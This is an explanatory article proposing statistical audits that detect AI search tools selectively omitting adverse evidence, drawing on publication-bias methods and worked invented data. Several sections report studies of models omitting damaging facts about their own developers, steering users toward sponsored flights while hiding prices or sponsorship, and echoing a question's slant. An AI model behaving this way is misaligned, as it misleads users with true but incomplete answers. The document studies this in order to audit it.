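# Auditing AI-supplied evidence for selective omission by statistical comparison

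## What selective omission is and what an outside auditor can see

AI search tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity answer a question by searching the web, writing a reply and linking to some of the pages they found. A reply can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate, because it can leave out evidence for the other side. Selective omission means leaving out relevant evidence in a way that depends on which side it supports, whether or not anyone intended it. The missing material is usually adverse evidence, meaning evidence against the conclusion an answer favours.

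An outside auditor, such as a regulator, a university group or a newspaper, can question an AI system that supplies evidence and read its answers. The auditor has no access to the model or the company's records, and so cannot directly see what evidence was left out. Instead, the auditor can collect many answers, estimate statistically what mix of evidence they would contain if the side a piece of evidence supports had no effect on whether it was included, and look for a gap between that mix and the actual one. Researchers have tried parts of this method, mostly for other purposes, but the full audit is still a proposal.

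### True sentences, wrong impression

Trials of antidepressants provide an example. de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, assembled 105 trials that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed. Suppose someone asks an AI system how the drugs have done in trials, and it replies that the FDA judged 53 antidepressant trials positive, journals published 52 of them, and later papers have cited the positive trials 92 times on average. All three figures are correct, but the reply leaves out the other 52 trials in the set, which the FDA considered negative or questionable. Their existence doesn't necessarily mean that the drugs fail, and de Vries and colleagues consider antidepressants effective, but 53 positive trials out of 105 is a much weaker record than the reply suggests.

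A lie detector would not flag that reply. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of how to catch language models stating things they believe to be false, explicitly excludes misleading but true statements. A citation check would not flag it either. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten AI search models and found that 30.6% distorted the page they pointed to. A checker can find these distortions by opening the links, but a reply has no links to evidence it omits.

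Brevity is harder to separate from selective omission, since every short answer leaves out most of what people know about a subject. Omission is selective when a study's findings affect whether it is left out. An answer that drops half of the favourable studies and half of the adverse ones is merely brief, but one that drops a tenth of the favourable studies and nine tenths of the adverse ones is selective, even if it runs to three pages. Refusal differs from both because the user can see that an answer is missing and look elsewhere.

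Selective omission, as defined here, does not require a motive, and the model itself need not be responsible. In *The Reasons AI May Act Secretive*, published in Communications of the ACM, Peter Swimm, a former Microsoft manager who now runs a conversational AI agency, points out that users of consumer products reach the model through a layer of rules, and an omission can originate there. A search ranking that happens to push critical studies down the page can also cause one. An outside auditor observes the product as a whole and can tell only that it omits evidence, not which part is responsible or whether the omission was intended.

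### Where a piece of evidence can drop out

A published study can disappear at five points on its way to the reader of an AI answer.

| Stage of loss | What happened | What an outside auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Never indexed | The search index behind the system does not hold the page | Nothing, unless a search with other tools turns the page up |
| Not retrieved | The index holds the page, but the system's queries did not return it | At most, some of the queries |
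| Retrieved but not opened | The title and a snippet came back, and the system did not fetch the page | On some developer interfaces, a list of results |
| Opened but not cited | The system fetched the page, and the answer does not link to it | Sometimes a log entry, or a visit in the publisher's own server log |
| Cited but not described | The link appears, and the adverse finding does not | The answer, the link and usually the page |

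The companies' documentation confirms that these are separate steps. Google says its AI search features draw on pages from its Search index, and that the model generates additional queries related to the one the user typed. AWS's *Web Search*, the documentation for Amazon's tool, distinguishes an index that Amazon maintains, a search operation that returns titles, addresses and snippets, and a separate fetch operation. A model that works this way can skip a study after seeing only a short snippet of it.

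How much of this an outsider can see depends on the interface they use. OpenAI gives developers a log that records searching, opening a page and looking for text within a page as separate actions. It also provides a "sources" field, which is often longer than the list of citations. The documentation describes this field both as all URLs retrieved and as the URLs the model consulted, so it is unclear whether the model read every page listed. The older Chat Completions interface does not give developers complete source lists.

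Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, measured the gap between pages visited and pages cited in about 14,000 answers from spring 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited roughly ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. OpenAI's GPT-4o showed almost no gap, which Strauss and colleagues attributed to trimmed logs, since 7% of its citations pointed to pages missing from those logs. Of all the answers, 15.6% involved no recorded search, so there is no record of what they left out. The study focused on credit for publishers and did not record which side the uncited pages supported. A page can also go uncited because it repeats another.

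More recent captures suggest that an outside auditor can see even less. In *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) searched the July 2026 output of four services for any list of sources larger than the one the answer credits. They work for a company that sells such measurements, though these findings do little to promote that business. On the Perplexity and Gemini developer interfaces, the two lists were identical in every response. Google's AI Overviews offered only one list. ChatGPT's consumer interface exposed 1,481 search results and credited 604 URLs, only five of which were among those results. Mehri and colleagues conclude that the source list is produced together with the answer and does not show what the system retrieved and then left out. The Perplexity result does not necessarily contradict the 2025 figures, because the earlier study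 counted links in the running text, while the later one compared two fields of the response.

Publishers can provide some of the missing information. When a system fetches pages while answering, each site's server log records the visit, whether or not the answer cites the page. This works only for sites that agree to share their logs, and a visit does not prove that the system used the page.

Even the last stage, which is nominally public, is only partly visible to an auditor. Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the distinct pages their ten models cited. The failures clustered on forums and question-and-answer sites, so an auditor who reads only the pages that download will see a skewed sample.

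A source can also be missing by chance, because AI answers vary from one run to the next. A source that appears in half of all answers will be absent from three consecutive answers one time in eight. Mehri and colleagues calculate that three absences in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a source that appears in up to 63% of answers. A study missing from one answer is therefore very weak evidence of selective omission.

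### Why checking quotations cannot reveal omission

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) recognized the limits of sentence-by-sentence checking, though they built one of the first systems around it. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* describes their system, GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backed each answer with a verbatim quotation from a page found through Google Search. On one set of factual questions, human raters judged the best version's answers both plausible and sufficiently supported by the quotation 80% of the time. But Menick and colleagues wrote that this kind of evidence "does not rule out claims supported by cherry-picked evidence", and gave the example of a study that looks convincing to anyone unaware that several others failed to replicate it.

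Verification compares a claim with a quotation, so its result is the same whether no contrary study exists or twenty do. GopherCite's training had the same limitation. The reward model, which scored candidate answers, received the chosen quotation but not the full documents, so its scores could not account for the rest of the page. Menick and colleagues suggested using a second AI system to look for evidence against the claim. If this works, it does so by bringing in material from outside the answer.

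Models have had difficulty detecting omissions from the text alone. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) removed phrases and sentences from the evidence given to fact-checking models and tested whether the models recognized that necessary information was missing. Accuracy ranged from 21% for missing adverbial phrases to 63% for missing dates. Those models are now outdated, but the difficulty persists. *RCMN* (2026), a benchmark on misleading public messages, found that models given a claim and its context could often infer how readers would interpret it, but were considerably less reliable at identifying how it misled, especially when that depended on omitted information.

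### What research on publication bias offers

Medicine had this problem long before AI search. Publication bias is the tendency for studies with favourable or statistically significant results to be published more often than others. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a comparison of antidepressant trials in which 94% appeared positive according to the publications and 51% according to the FDA. de Vries and colleagues tracked 52 negative or questionable trials in their own set and found that 25 were published in journals. Ten of those were reported as positive because their authors dropped unfavourable outcomes or changed which outcome counted as the main one. Most of the other 15 articles presented the result too favourably, and four stated unambiguously that the drug had not beaten placebo in that trial.

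Researchers could count the omitted drug trials because companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use for a drug's approval. Psychotherapy has no such registry, so researchers in that field have had to rely on statistical signs of an excess of positive findings.

The best-known of these signs is the funnel plot, which Afonso, Ramirez-Campillo and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Perils of Misinterpreting and Misusing “Publication Bias” in Meta-analyses*. Each study is a dot, placed horizontally by the size of the effect it found and vertically by its precision. Large studies cluster near the top. Small ones scatter widely at the bottom, and since chance should push their estimates up as often as down, the full set forms a symmetrical inverted funnel. If small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, one lower corner is empty, and a reader can tell from the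 gap roughly where the missing studies should be.

A funnel plot requires an effect size and a standard error (a measure of how far chance is likely to have moved the estimate) for every study, but the hospital web pages and news articles that an AI cites have neither. The deeper obstacle is that no theory predicts what mix of favourable and adverse links an even-handed search system would return, in the way that sampling theory predicts how honest studies scatter around a true effect. The auditor has to choose that mix, called the reference distribution, and defend the choice.

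The method is also unreliable in meta-analysis, the field it comes from. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues warn in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* against equating a lopsided funnel with publication bias, because it has other possible causes. For instance, small trials may have treated sicker patients. Afonso and colleagues report that 41 medical researchers judged asymmetry correctly in only 52.5% of the plots they were shown, each of which contained ten studies, and that formal tests can miss real bias even with more than 50 studies.

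Citation bias is more closely related to selective omission. To measure it, a researcher takes a known list of studies, labels each one, and counts how often later authors cite each kind, which requires no standard errors. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* found that studies reporting harm from bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as studies reporting none. *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* found a far larger skew for the stroke drug tPA, with positive trials cited more than three times as often as neutral ones and nearly ten times as often as negative ones. An auditor of AI answers can use the same method by replacing the list of studies with a candidate pool, meaning the relevant sources an answer could have cited. In both settings, part of any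 citation gap may reflect the prominence of the sources and not a preference for positive results. For example, positive antidepressant trials appeared in journals with a higher median impact factor than negative ones, 3.5 against 2.4.

### The statistical terms and an invented data set

An invented data set illustrates the remaining terms. An auditor asks an AI search tool 200 questions about medical treatments and receives one answer to each, with six citations per answer and 1,200 in all. The auditor labels 300 citations as adverse to the conclusion the answer favours and the other 900 as favourable. Sixty answers contain no adverse citation.

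The null hypothesis is the unremarkable explanation that a test tries to rule out, in this case that the tool's choice of sources does not depend on which side they support. A test measures how far the data depart from what we would expect if the null hypothesis were true. For example, Seo and colleagues scored citations for three kinds of failure, which occurred at rates of 5.1%, 30.6% and 27.1%. If the failures were independent of one another, all three should coincide in 0.051 × 0.306 × 0.271, or 0.42%, of citations, which matches the observed rate. This agreement does not prove that the failures are independent. The same assumption predicts that 17.8% of citations should fail only on the suitability of the source, but 19.8% did, a difference far too large to be chance among 761,495 citations.

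In the invented data, a quarter of the citations are adverse. This fits the null hypothesis perfectly if a quarter of the relevant evidence is adverse, but badly if half is. The 60 answers without an adverse citation are also ambiguous, because some treatments have little evidence against them.

A false positive is a test result that signals selective omission where there is none. By convention, researchers often accept a 5% risk of one, so an auditor who tests 20 even-handed systems should expect to wrongly accuse one. Power is the chance that a test detects an omission of a given size when it is present. At 50% power, the test misses half of all omissions of that size, so a clean result is weak evidence that a system is even-handed.

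The odds ratio measures the size of an omission. Odds are the number of cases where something happens divided by the number where it does not. In the invented data, 300 citations are adverse and 900 are not, so the odds that a citation is adverse are 1 to 3. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the citations in an even-handed selection would have been adverse, which is odds of 2 to 3. The odds ratio is then 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the two selections' odds.

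An odds ratio can make omission look more selective than the underlying percentages do. In the antidepressant data, journals published 52 positive trials and left out one, and published 25 negative trials and left out 27, which gives an odds ratio of about 56. But positive trials were only about twice as likely to be published, at 98% compared with 48% for negative trials. Kicinski (2013), in *Publication Bias in Recent Meta-Analyses*, used a ratio of probabilities, dividing the probability that a meta-analysis includes a significant favourable result by the probability that it includes any other result. An audit that reports either kind of ratio should also give the underlying percentages.

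## Pooling many answers to look for one-sided patterns

The simplest way to pool answers is to count what they contain. The auditor samples questions, preferably by a rule fixed in advance so that nobody can pick the ones on which the system does badly. They then split each answer into statements or citations, label each item as for or against, and count either the share of items against or the number of one-sided answers (those that present evidence or arguments for only one side). Finally, they compare the result with what an even-handed system would produce. Researchers have carried out the earlier steps on commercial AI search tools, but working out what an even-handed system would produce is harder.

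The auditor needs many answers because one proves very little. In the invented data set, each of the 200 answers about medical treatments has six citations. Suppose that 30% of the relevant evidence on every treatment is adverse, and that the tool picks each citation independently and without regard to side. Each citation then has a 70% chance of being favourable, so the chance that an answer cites nothing adverse is 0.7^6, or 11.8%, even though the tool is even-handed. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models' own preferences affect the information they give, could likewise measure bias across a set of answers but could not determine whether any particular answer was biased.

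### Expected and observed counts

If 11.8% of answers should lack an adverse citation, the auditor expects about 24 such answers out of 200. In the invented data, 60 answers lack one. Chance would typically move the count by four or five in either direction, so an excess of 36 looks like strong evidence of selective omission.

But the calculation used the same share of adverse evidence for every treatment. Suppose instead that the share is 10% for half the treatments and 50% for the other half, which still averages 30%. The chance of six favourable citations is then 0.9^6, or 53.1%, for the first group and 0.5^6, or 1.6%, for the second. The auditor should expect 53 one-sided answers from the first hundred questions and one or two from the second, about 55 in all. An even-handed tool would produce 60 or more in roughly one audit in six, so the apparent excess nearly disappears.

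Compared with a uniform 30%, the expected number rises because the treatments with little adverse evidence gain 41 one-sided answers, while the others can lose only ten. Any variation around the average has this effect, so an auditor who applies one average to every question will expect too few one-sided answers and will be biased towards accusing the system.

The total number of adverse citations, by contrast, depends on the average and not on the spread. The table gives both expected counts under four assumptions about the invented data.

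| Assumed share of adverse evidence | Expected answers with no adverse citation | Expected adverse citations |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for every treatment | 24 | 360 |
| 10% for half, 50% for half | 55 | 360 |
| 25% for every treatment | 36 | 300 |
| 10% for half, 40% for half | 58 | 300 |
| Invented data, as observed | 60 | 300 |

Under the second assumption, the number of one-sided answers is unremarkable, but 60 adverse citations are still missing. Under the fourth, both counts are consistent with an even-handed tool. Whether the 200 answers suggest selective omission therefore depends on facts about the treatments that the answers do not contain.

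The auditor has to work out the expected number of one-sided answers question by question. If a share p of the evidence on a question is adverse and the answer has n citations, the chance of a one-sided answer is (1 − p)^n. Adding these chances over all the questions gives the expected number. Each p must come from outside the answers, for example from a pool of candidate evidence that the auditor assembles for that question. The formula also assumes that citations within an answer are independent. They often are not, which is another reason to expect more one-sided answers than the formula gives.

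### The parallel with excess significance

Meta-analysts use a test with the same structure. They add up each study's power, its chance of reaching statistical significance, to get the expected number of significant results. If ten studies each have 40% power, about four should be significant. Nine would suggest that nonsignificant studies went unpublished, or that researchers reworked their analyses until they reached significance.

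Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007) proposed this comparison in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*, and found a clear or possible excess in six of eight large meta-analyses of clinical trials. The test covers an excess from any cause, including publication bias, selective analysis and fabricated data, but like a count of one-sided answers, it does not identify the cause.

The test also pools results the way an audit of AI answers should. *Evaluation of Excess Significance Bias in Animal Studies of Neurological Diseases* describes estimating the power of each study separately, adding up the estimates within each meta-analysis, and then adding the observed and expected counts across meta-analyses. Ioannidis and Trikalinos recommended pooling across similar meta-analyses because a single research question usually has too few studies for the test to detect much. Similarly,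 six citations in one AI answer are too few for an audit to detect much.

A known weakness of the test is that the expected count depends on each study's power, which must be calculated from an assumed effect size because nobody knows the true one. According to Replication Index, a website about the credibility of published research, the usual version works well when the studies estimate similar effects, but may falsely suggest bias when it underestimates average power. Setting expectations is harder for an auditor of AI answers, who has to research the share of adverse evidence separately for each question, while a meta-analyst can calculate every study's power from one assumed effect size. A counting test with expectations set this way is still a proposal for AI answers.

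### What DeepTRACE counted

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did the counting part on public AI search tools in *DeepTRACE*. They used 303 questions, of which 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a nonpartisan website that sets out the arguments on contested issues. The other 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine and were not used to measure one-sidedness. The team used browser scripts to put every question to nine systems, because the developer interfaces left out parts of the answers that the audit needed. Some systems were ordinary AI search engines, and others were deep research tools, which run many searches and write a long report.

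A language model then split each answer into statements and labeled each statement as agreeing with the view implied in the question, disagreeing with it, or neutral. Venkit and colleagues call an answer one-sided unless it contains both pro and con statements. Under this definition, a long report that supports the implied view in all but one dissenting sentence is not one-sided, while an answer made up entirely of neutral statements is.

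In results dated 27 August 2025, the deep research tools gave one-sided answers to between 54.7% and 94.8% of the debate questions. Venkit and colleagues published a version with fuller tables at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. These tables list eleven configurations, although the text still refers to nine systems.

| Configuration | Type | Statements per answer | One-sided answers |
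|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | Search | 10.5 | 48.7% |
| You.com | Search | 13.9 | 51.6% |
| Perplexity | Search | 18.8 | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.5 | Search | 12.0 | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | Search | 34.9 | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | Deep research | 141.6 | 54.7% |
| YouChat | Deep research | 52.7 | 63.1% |
| Perplexity | Deep research | 30.1 | 63.1% |
| Gemini | Deep research | 23.9 | 80.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | Deep research | 36.7 | 94.8% |
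| YouChat ARI | Deep research | 39.1 | 0.0% |

The deep research tool in the last row included both sides every time, which puts it outside the published range of 54.7% to 94.8%, but the text of the 2026 version repeats that range.

The percentages are also hard to compare, because longer answers have more chances to include a dissenting statement. Suppose that one statement in twenty went against the question's slant and that statements were independent. About 60% of ten-statement answers would then be one-sided, but fewer than 0.1% of 142-statement answers. On that assumption, Bing's 48.7% is unremarkable, while the similar figure for GPT-5's deep research mode is far higher than chance would produce. The real contrast is probably smaller, since statements in one report tend to lean the same way. Only 12.4% of the statements in Gemini's reports addressed the question, or about three per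 report, so each report had few chances to include a dissenting one.

DeepTRACE applies fixed bands, derived from a study of users, rather than an expected count for each question. It treats a one-sided rate below 20% as acceptable and a rate of 40% or more as problematic. In the 2026 version, Venkit and colleagues describe the bands as illustrative. The bands imply that nearly every answer should include both sides, whatever the evidence. In the invented example with 10% and 50% adverse evidence, an even-handed tool would give one-sided answers 27% of the time overall and 53% of the time on the first group of treatments. DeepTRACE would rate the tool problematic on that group.

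The pro and con labels, on which the one-sided rate depends, may also be unreliable. Venkit and colleagues checked two of the language model's other judgements against human annotators, using 100 items for each. The correlation was 0.72 for how confident an answer sounded and 0.62 for whether a source supported a statement, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They report no such check for the pro and con labels. A single wrong label can change an answer's classification if it creates or removes the only dissenting statement.

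### Were the questions leading?

Someone who asks why something should be banned is asking for reasons to ban it. If DeepTRACE's questions were like this, a one-sided answer might show only that the system answered the question as asked.

Much of the evidence supports this objection. Venkit and colleagues refer to "leading debate queries", and their instructions to the labelling model describe the query as opinionated. One of their examples is the question of why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. In another, GPT-5's deep research mode was asked why we should ban bottled water and, separately, why we should not. Each answer was mostly one-sided, in favour of the position its question suggested.

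Leading questions cannot fully explain the one-sided answers, however, because all the systems faced the same wording and their one-sided rates still ranged from 0% to 94.8%. YouChat ARI's result suggests that a system can answer a slanted question and still mention the other side. In the bottled-water case, the answer opposing a ban cited a university where plastic bottle waste rose by 8.5% after it stopped selling bottled water. The answer supporting a ban omitted this finding, although it is equally relevant to that side of the argument.

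The rates are therefore best read as a measure of how far each system follows the user's slant. Venkit and colleagues regard this as a fault because it can confine users to an echo chamber. But the rates do not show that any system has its own slant. Asking neutral versions of the same 168 questions would help to separate a system's own slant from its tendency to follow the user's, but DeepTRACE reports no such comparison. Researchers have studied paired political prompts for a related purpose.

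### How opposite slants cancel

Pooling can also hide the pattern it is meant to reveal. If an auditor labelled every statement in the two bottled-water answers as for or against a ban and then pooled the labels, the result could look fairly balanced even though neither reader had received a balanced answer.

The invented data can produce the same illusion. Suppose that 100 of the 200 answers recommend the treatment and 100 advise against it, and that three quarters of the citations in each group support the answer's own conclusion. The first group then has 450 citations in favour of the treatment and 150 against, and the second has the reverse. An auditor who labels citations by whether they favour the treatment will count 600 on each side, but one who labels them by whether they support the answer's conclusion will find that 900 do and 300 do not.

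Labelling by conclusion avoids the cancellation but loses the direction of the slant. A tool that always praises treatments can have the same counts as one that praises half and condemns half. An auditor should keep both labels and examine the results by group before averaging them. The choice of groups matters a great deal, and the most informative ones are often defined by who benefits from the omission.

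### Testing whether the slant follows an interest

In a directional test, the auditor checks whether adverse evidence is scarcer when someone would want it left out. This could be a sponsor, the system's developer, or a user who wants to hear that they are right. The auditor compares answers to questions where someone has this interest with answers to similar questions where that interest is absent.

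Suppose in the invented data the makers of 100 treatments advertise with the search tool's owner, and the makers of the other 100 do not. Adverse sources make up 120 of the 600 citations for advertised treatments, or 20%, and 180 of the 600 for the rest, or 30%. The odds ratio is 0.58. The auditor does not have to decide what share of the evidence on each treatment is adverse, provided the two groups are alike in that respect. Length limits and a general preference for prominent sources affect both groups, so they cannot easily explain the gap.

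The groups may differ to begin with, because companies might advertise their best drugs, which would naturally have less evidence against them. A second search tool with no such advertisers can help test this. If it also cites 20% adverse sources for the advertised drugs and 30% for the others, the difference probably comes from the treatments themselves. If it cites 30% for both, the first tool may be omitting adverse evidence about the advertised drugs. A directional test also cannot detect an omission that affects both groups equally.

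#### Developers

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) ran a test of this kind on AI companies. They gathered 206 negative news stories about seven companies and had 21 models made by those companies discuss them, using 25 prompt templates that ranged from asking for a summary to asking whether the user should boycott the company. Other AI models scored each response from 1 to 5 on language, content and completeness, and Finke and Casper averaged the three scores. A high completeness score meant that the response left out information damaging to the company.

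Some models may be more favourable to every company, and some scandals may be milder than others, so the analysis gives each model, story, template and judge its own baseline. It estimates how much more favourable a company's models are to that company than these baselines predict. To see how large an effect chance could produce, Finke and Casper shuffled the unexplained part of the scores a million times. They registered the hypotheses and the method before running the experiment, and they corrected for testing seven companies at once.

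Models from four companies favoured their maker. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible favouritism, the estimates were 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. The xAI estimate equals about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale. The estimates for Alibaba, Meta and Google were close to zero. A separate check found no sign that the judging models favoured their own makers.

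The main limitation for an audit of omission is that the score combines omission with tone and opinion. A model could include every damaging fact and still earn a favourable score by advising the user not to worry. Some of the measured favouritism toward Anthropic may also be disbelief. A keyword search flagged possible doubts about whether the story was genuine in 22% of the responses by Anthropic's models to stories about Anthropic, compared with 9% for stories about other companies. Disbelief that falls mainly on bad news about a model's own maker would still be a form of bias, however. Finke and Casper also supplied the full article in all but one template, so their experiment tests what a model does with evidence it has been given, not whether a search tool would have found the article.

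Betley and colleagues came closer to measuring how models select evidence. Their imaginary user has an interesting job at one AI company and an offer of a better-paid but duller job at another. The user asks only for relevant research papers with two-sentence summaries. The researchers rotated Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI through the two roles, which should not affect what the research literature contains.

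Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, did answer differently depending on Anthropic's role in the choice. One paper on "job crafting" argues that employees can reshape their work to make it more meaningful, and these answers usually cite it as a reason to take the duller job. The model cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper in terms more favourable to leaving when Anthropic had made the offer, with an average score of 60 out of 100 against 53. The paper is real and relevant, so a user would see nothing wrong with an answer that included it or one that left it out.

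Betley and colleagues have a formula for the minimum share of answers that the interest changed, assuming it pushes answers in only one direction. For the job-crafting paper, the formula gives (0.50 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or at least 41% of the answers in which Anthropic made the offer. It does not identify which answers changed, but the model did mention a possible conflict of interest in 54.6% of its responses in that situation, while most of the other models mentioned one in fewer than 1%.

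All the Claude models in the job test leaned towards Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. An auditor who pooled Claude and Gemini answers into one measure of developer bias would understate Claude's bias towards Anthropic. Betley and colleagues caution against using their results to rank companies, because they developed most of their tests on Claude models and may have found those models' weaknesses more easily.

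Auditors can sometimes create or remove the interest. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favoured the company associated with whichever identity the researchers had assigned them. Models told they were a fictional system called Kingo preferred the fictional company that had supposedly trained it. The experiment measured whether models associated companies with good or bad words, not which evidence they cited. Switching the assigned identity could also be useful in an audit, because it changes the interest while the model and the question stay fixed. The auditor would need an interface that allows this, which an ordinary consumer product may not offer.

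#### Sponsors

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial interests by simulating a flight-booking assistant. Hidden instructions encouraged but did not require the model to favour certain airlines. Each trial used randomly chosen sponsors, so an airline's reputation could not explain the results. Given a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one costing nearly twice as much, 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

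In a second experiment, on omission, the user asked to book a particular flight and the model knew of a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about cost, flight duration or stopovers, so a fact-checker would have passed the answers on those points. But on average, 21% of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight concealed prices, and 65% did not disclose the sponsorship. Mostly weaker models concealed prices, and many of the stronger ones almost never did. Even the stronger models often failed to disclose the sponsorship, with rates of 89% for GPT-5.1 and 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

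Because the sponsor was chosen at random, an assistant that was only informing the user should describe the sponsored flight as the better one at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 95% of the answers that mentioned the flight. Random choice provides no such benchmark for concealment, so to attribute a missing price to sponsorship, an auditor would also need to know how often the same model leaves out prices when there is no sponsor.

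The flight experiment also contains a real example of cancellation. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 3 Pro brought up the sponsored flight for 66% of users who seemed poor and 93% of those who seemed well off. Llama-4 Maverick showed the reverse pattern, bringing it up for 53% of poorer users and 31% of richer ones. Averaging the two models would give 60% for poorer users and 62% for richer ones, concealing both patterns.

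These experiments show how models behave when an operator asks them to favour a sponsor, not whether any company currently gives such instructions. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no publicly documented product that discloses an open auction for placing sponsored content inside the text of an answer. Eligible ChatGPT users on the Free and Go plans may see ads below answers, and OpenAI states that the ads do not influence those answers.

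An auditor could use a directional test to check OpenAI's statement from outside the company. The auditor would ask ChatGPT about products whose makers advertise on it and about similar products whose makers do not, then compare how much adverse evidence the answers cite. Repeating the questions on a paid plan without ads would give a second comparison, although any difference between the models behind the plans could confound it.

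Auditors would need to word their questions carefully. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the sponsorship experiments on twelve models and found that adding a user request of about thirty tokens removed the preference for sponsored recommendations in all of them, though the remedy did not apply to harmful sponsored products. An auditor who always asks for a comparison table could therefore find no bias in a system that steers users who simply ask what to buy.

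## Comparing cited sources with an independent search

An independent search lets the auditor estimate how much adverse evidence a system could have cited. The auditor researches each question with tools that the audited system does not control, then merges the results with the system's own citations to form the candidate pool. Judges who do not know which sources the system cited decide which sources in the pool are relevant and which side each one supports. A system that chose sources without regard to side would cite roughly the same share of the adverse sources as of the favourable ones.

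Researchers have used much of this design to study how scientists cite one another, and others have compared the links in AI answers with ordinary search results. Combining the two into a test of AI answers is still a proposal.

### Building the candidate pool

A single search in the user's own words may return mostly pages that share the question's slant. To build the pool, the auditor should run several versions of each query, including some about failures and harms, on more than one search engine.

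The auditor should also decide in advance how many search results to keep, because that choice can reverse a finding. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied 7,583 of the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. They scored the credibility of the cited sites from 0 to 1 and compared them with the results on the same page. On average, the summaries' sources scored lower than the top search result (0.740 against 0.777) but higher than the first page as a whole (0.728 against 0.618). A comparison of adverse evidence could reverse in the same way if critical pages tend to rank lower.

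One study can appear in the pool several times, as a journal article, a preprint and a press release, so the auditor has to merge duplicates. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, therefore counted studies rather than links. In July 2026 they put questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical research, to three chatbots. Each review lists the studies its authors judged eligible, which gave the researchers a ready-made pool of 442 studies. An AI-assisted workflow matched the chatbots' citations to these studies, and one researcher checked every match by hand. The average answer cited 39.2% of the studies in the corresponding review. The figure was 63.1% for GPT-5.5, 37.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also cited the fewest studies.

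Auditors who have expert lists like these don't need to run a search, but the lists cover only a small share of the questions people ask. For news, *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) builds a pool of statements instead of sources. It gathers stories about the same event from outlets with different biases and uses them to identify important statements that one story leaves out.

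Adding the system's own citations to the pool creates a problem, because a page that the auditor's search missed enters the pool only if the system cited it. Every such page therefore counts as a success for the system's selection. Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019) avoided the equivalent problem in *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol*, a study of papers on bisphenol A. They searched a database and deliberately did not look for more papers in reference lists, which would have added papers that others had cited but still missed those that everyone had ignored. An auditor of AI answers cannot simply discard the system's extra citations, because they may include important evidence. It is safer to run the test twice, once on the merged pool and once on only the sources that the independent search found.

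Any result applies only to the pool, not to everything written on the question. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the same position in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, their work on deep research agents. They fix the pool before the evaluation begins and treat the pool's average direction as a target for the audit, not as the truth about the research question.

### Judging sources without knowing what the system cited

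A judge who knows that the system did not cite a source may be tempted to call it irrelevant, or adverse if they suspect the system of bias. The auditor should therefore present the sources in random order and hide which ones the system cited. Hiding the answer's conclusion also helps. Judges can label each source by whether it supports a fixed claim, such as "this treatment works", and the auditor can convert the labels into favourable and adverse afterwards.

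The relevance of the pages in the pool matters because systems rarely cite marginal sources. The Cochrane reviews in the chatbot study also listed 932 studies that the reviewers considered but excluded. The average answer cited 5.0% of these, compared with 39.2% of the included studies. If an auditor keen to find criticism lets many marginal adverse pages into the pool but holds favourable pages to a stricter standard, an even-handed system will appear to neglect adverse evidence.

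The rule for assigning a side can also change the balance of the pool. Urlings and colleagues classified each of their 169 publications in two ways. Classification by the authors' conclusions put 92 publications in support of the view that bisphenol A harms human health and 28 against it. Classification by the statistical significance of the main results put 40 in support and 36 against, with the rest mixed or reporting no such result. The choice made little difference to the estimate of citation bias, with an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.57 either way. But an auditor cannot know in advance whether the choice will matter, and should choose the rule before seeing the citations.

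A yes-or-no label also does not distinguish a weak study from a decisive one. Xiao and colleagues instead score each document from −1 to 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence, then compare the average score of the documents an agent read with that of the whole pool. In a test on 200 medical review questions, with about 16 studies per question and a limit of four search rounds, the mean gap between the two averages was 0.174. Four documents chosen at random would also miss the pool's average, so a gap of that size does not in itself indicate bias. Xiao and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.158 with a correction that uses the probability of the agent choosing each document, but an outside auditor does not have the logs of these probabilities.

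### Testing one answer, then many

The hypergeometric test calculates how often random selection would produce an answer with as little adverse evidence as the one observed. If a pool holds N sources, K of them adverse, and a tool picks n of them without regard to side, the chance that exactly k of its picks are adverse is

P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

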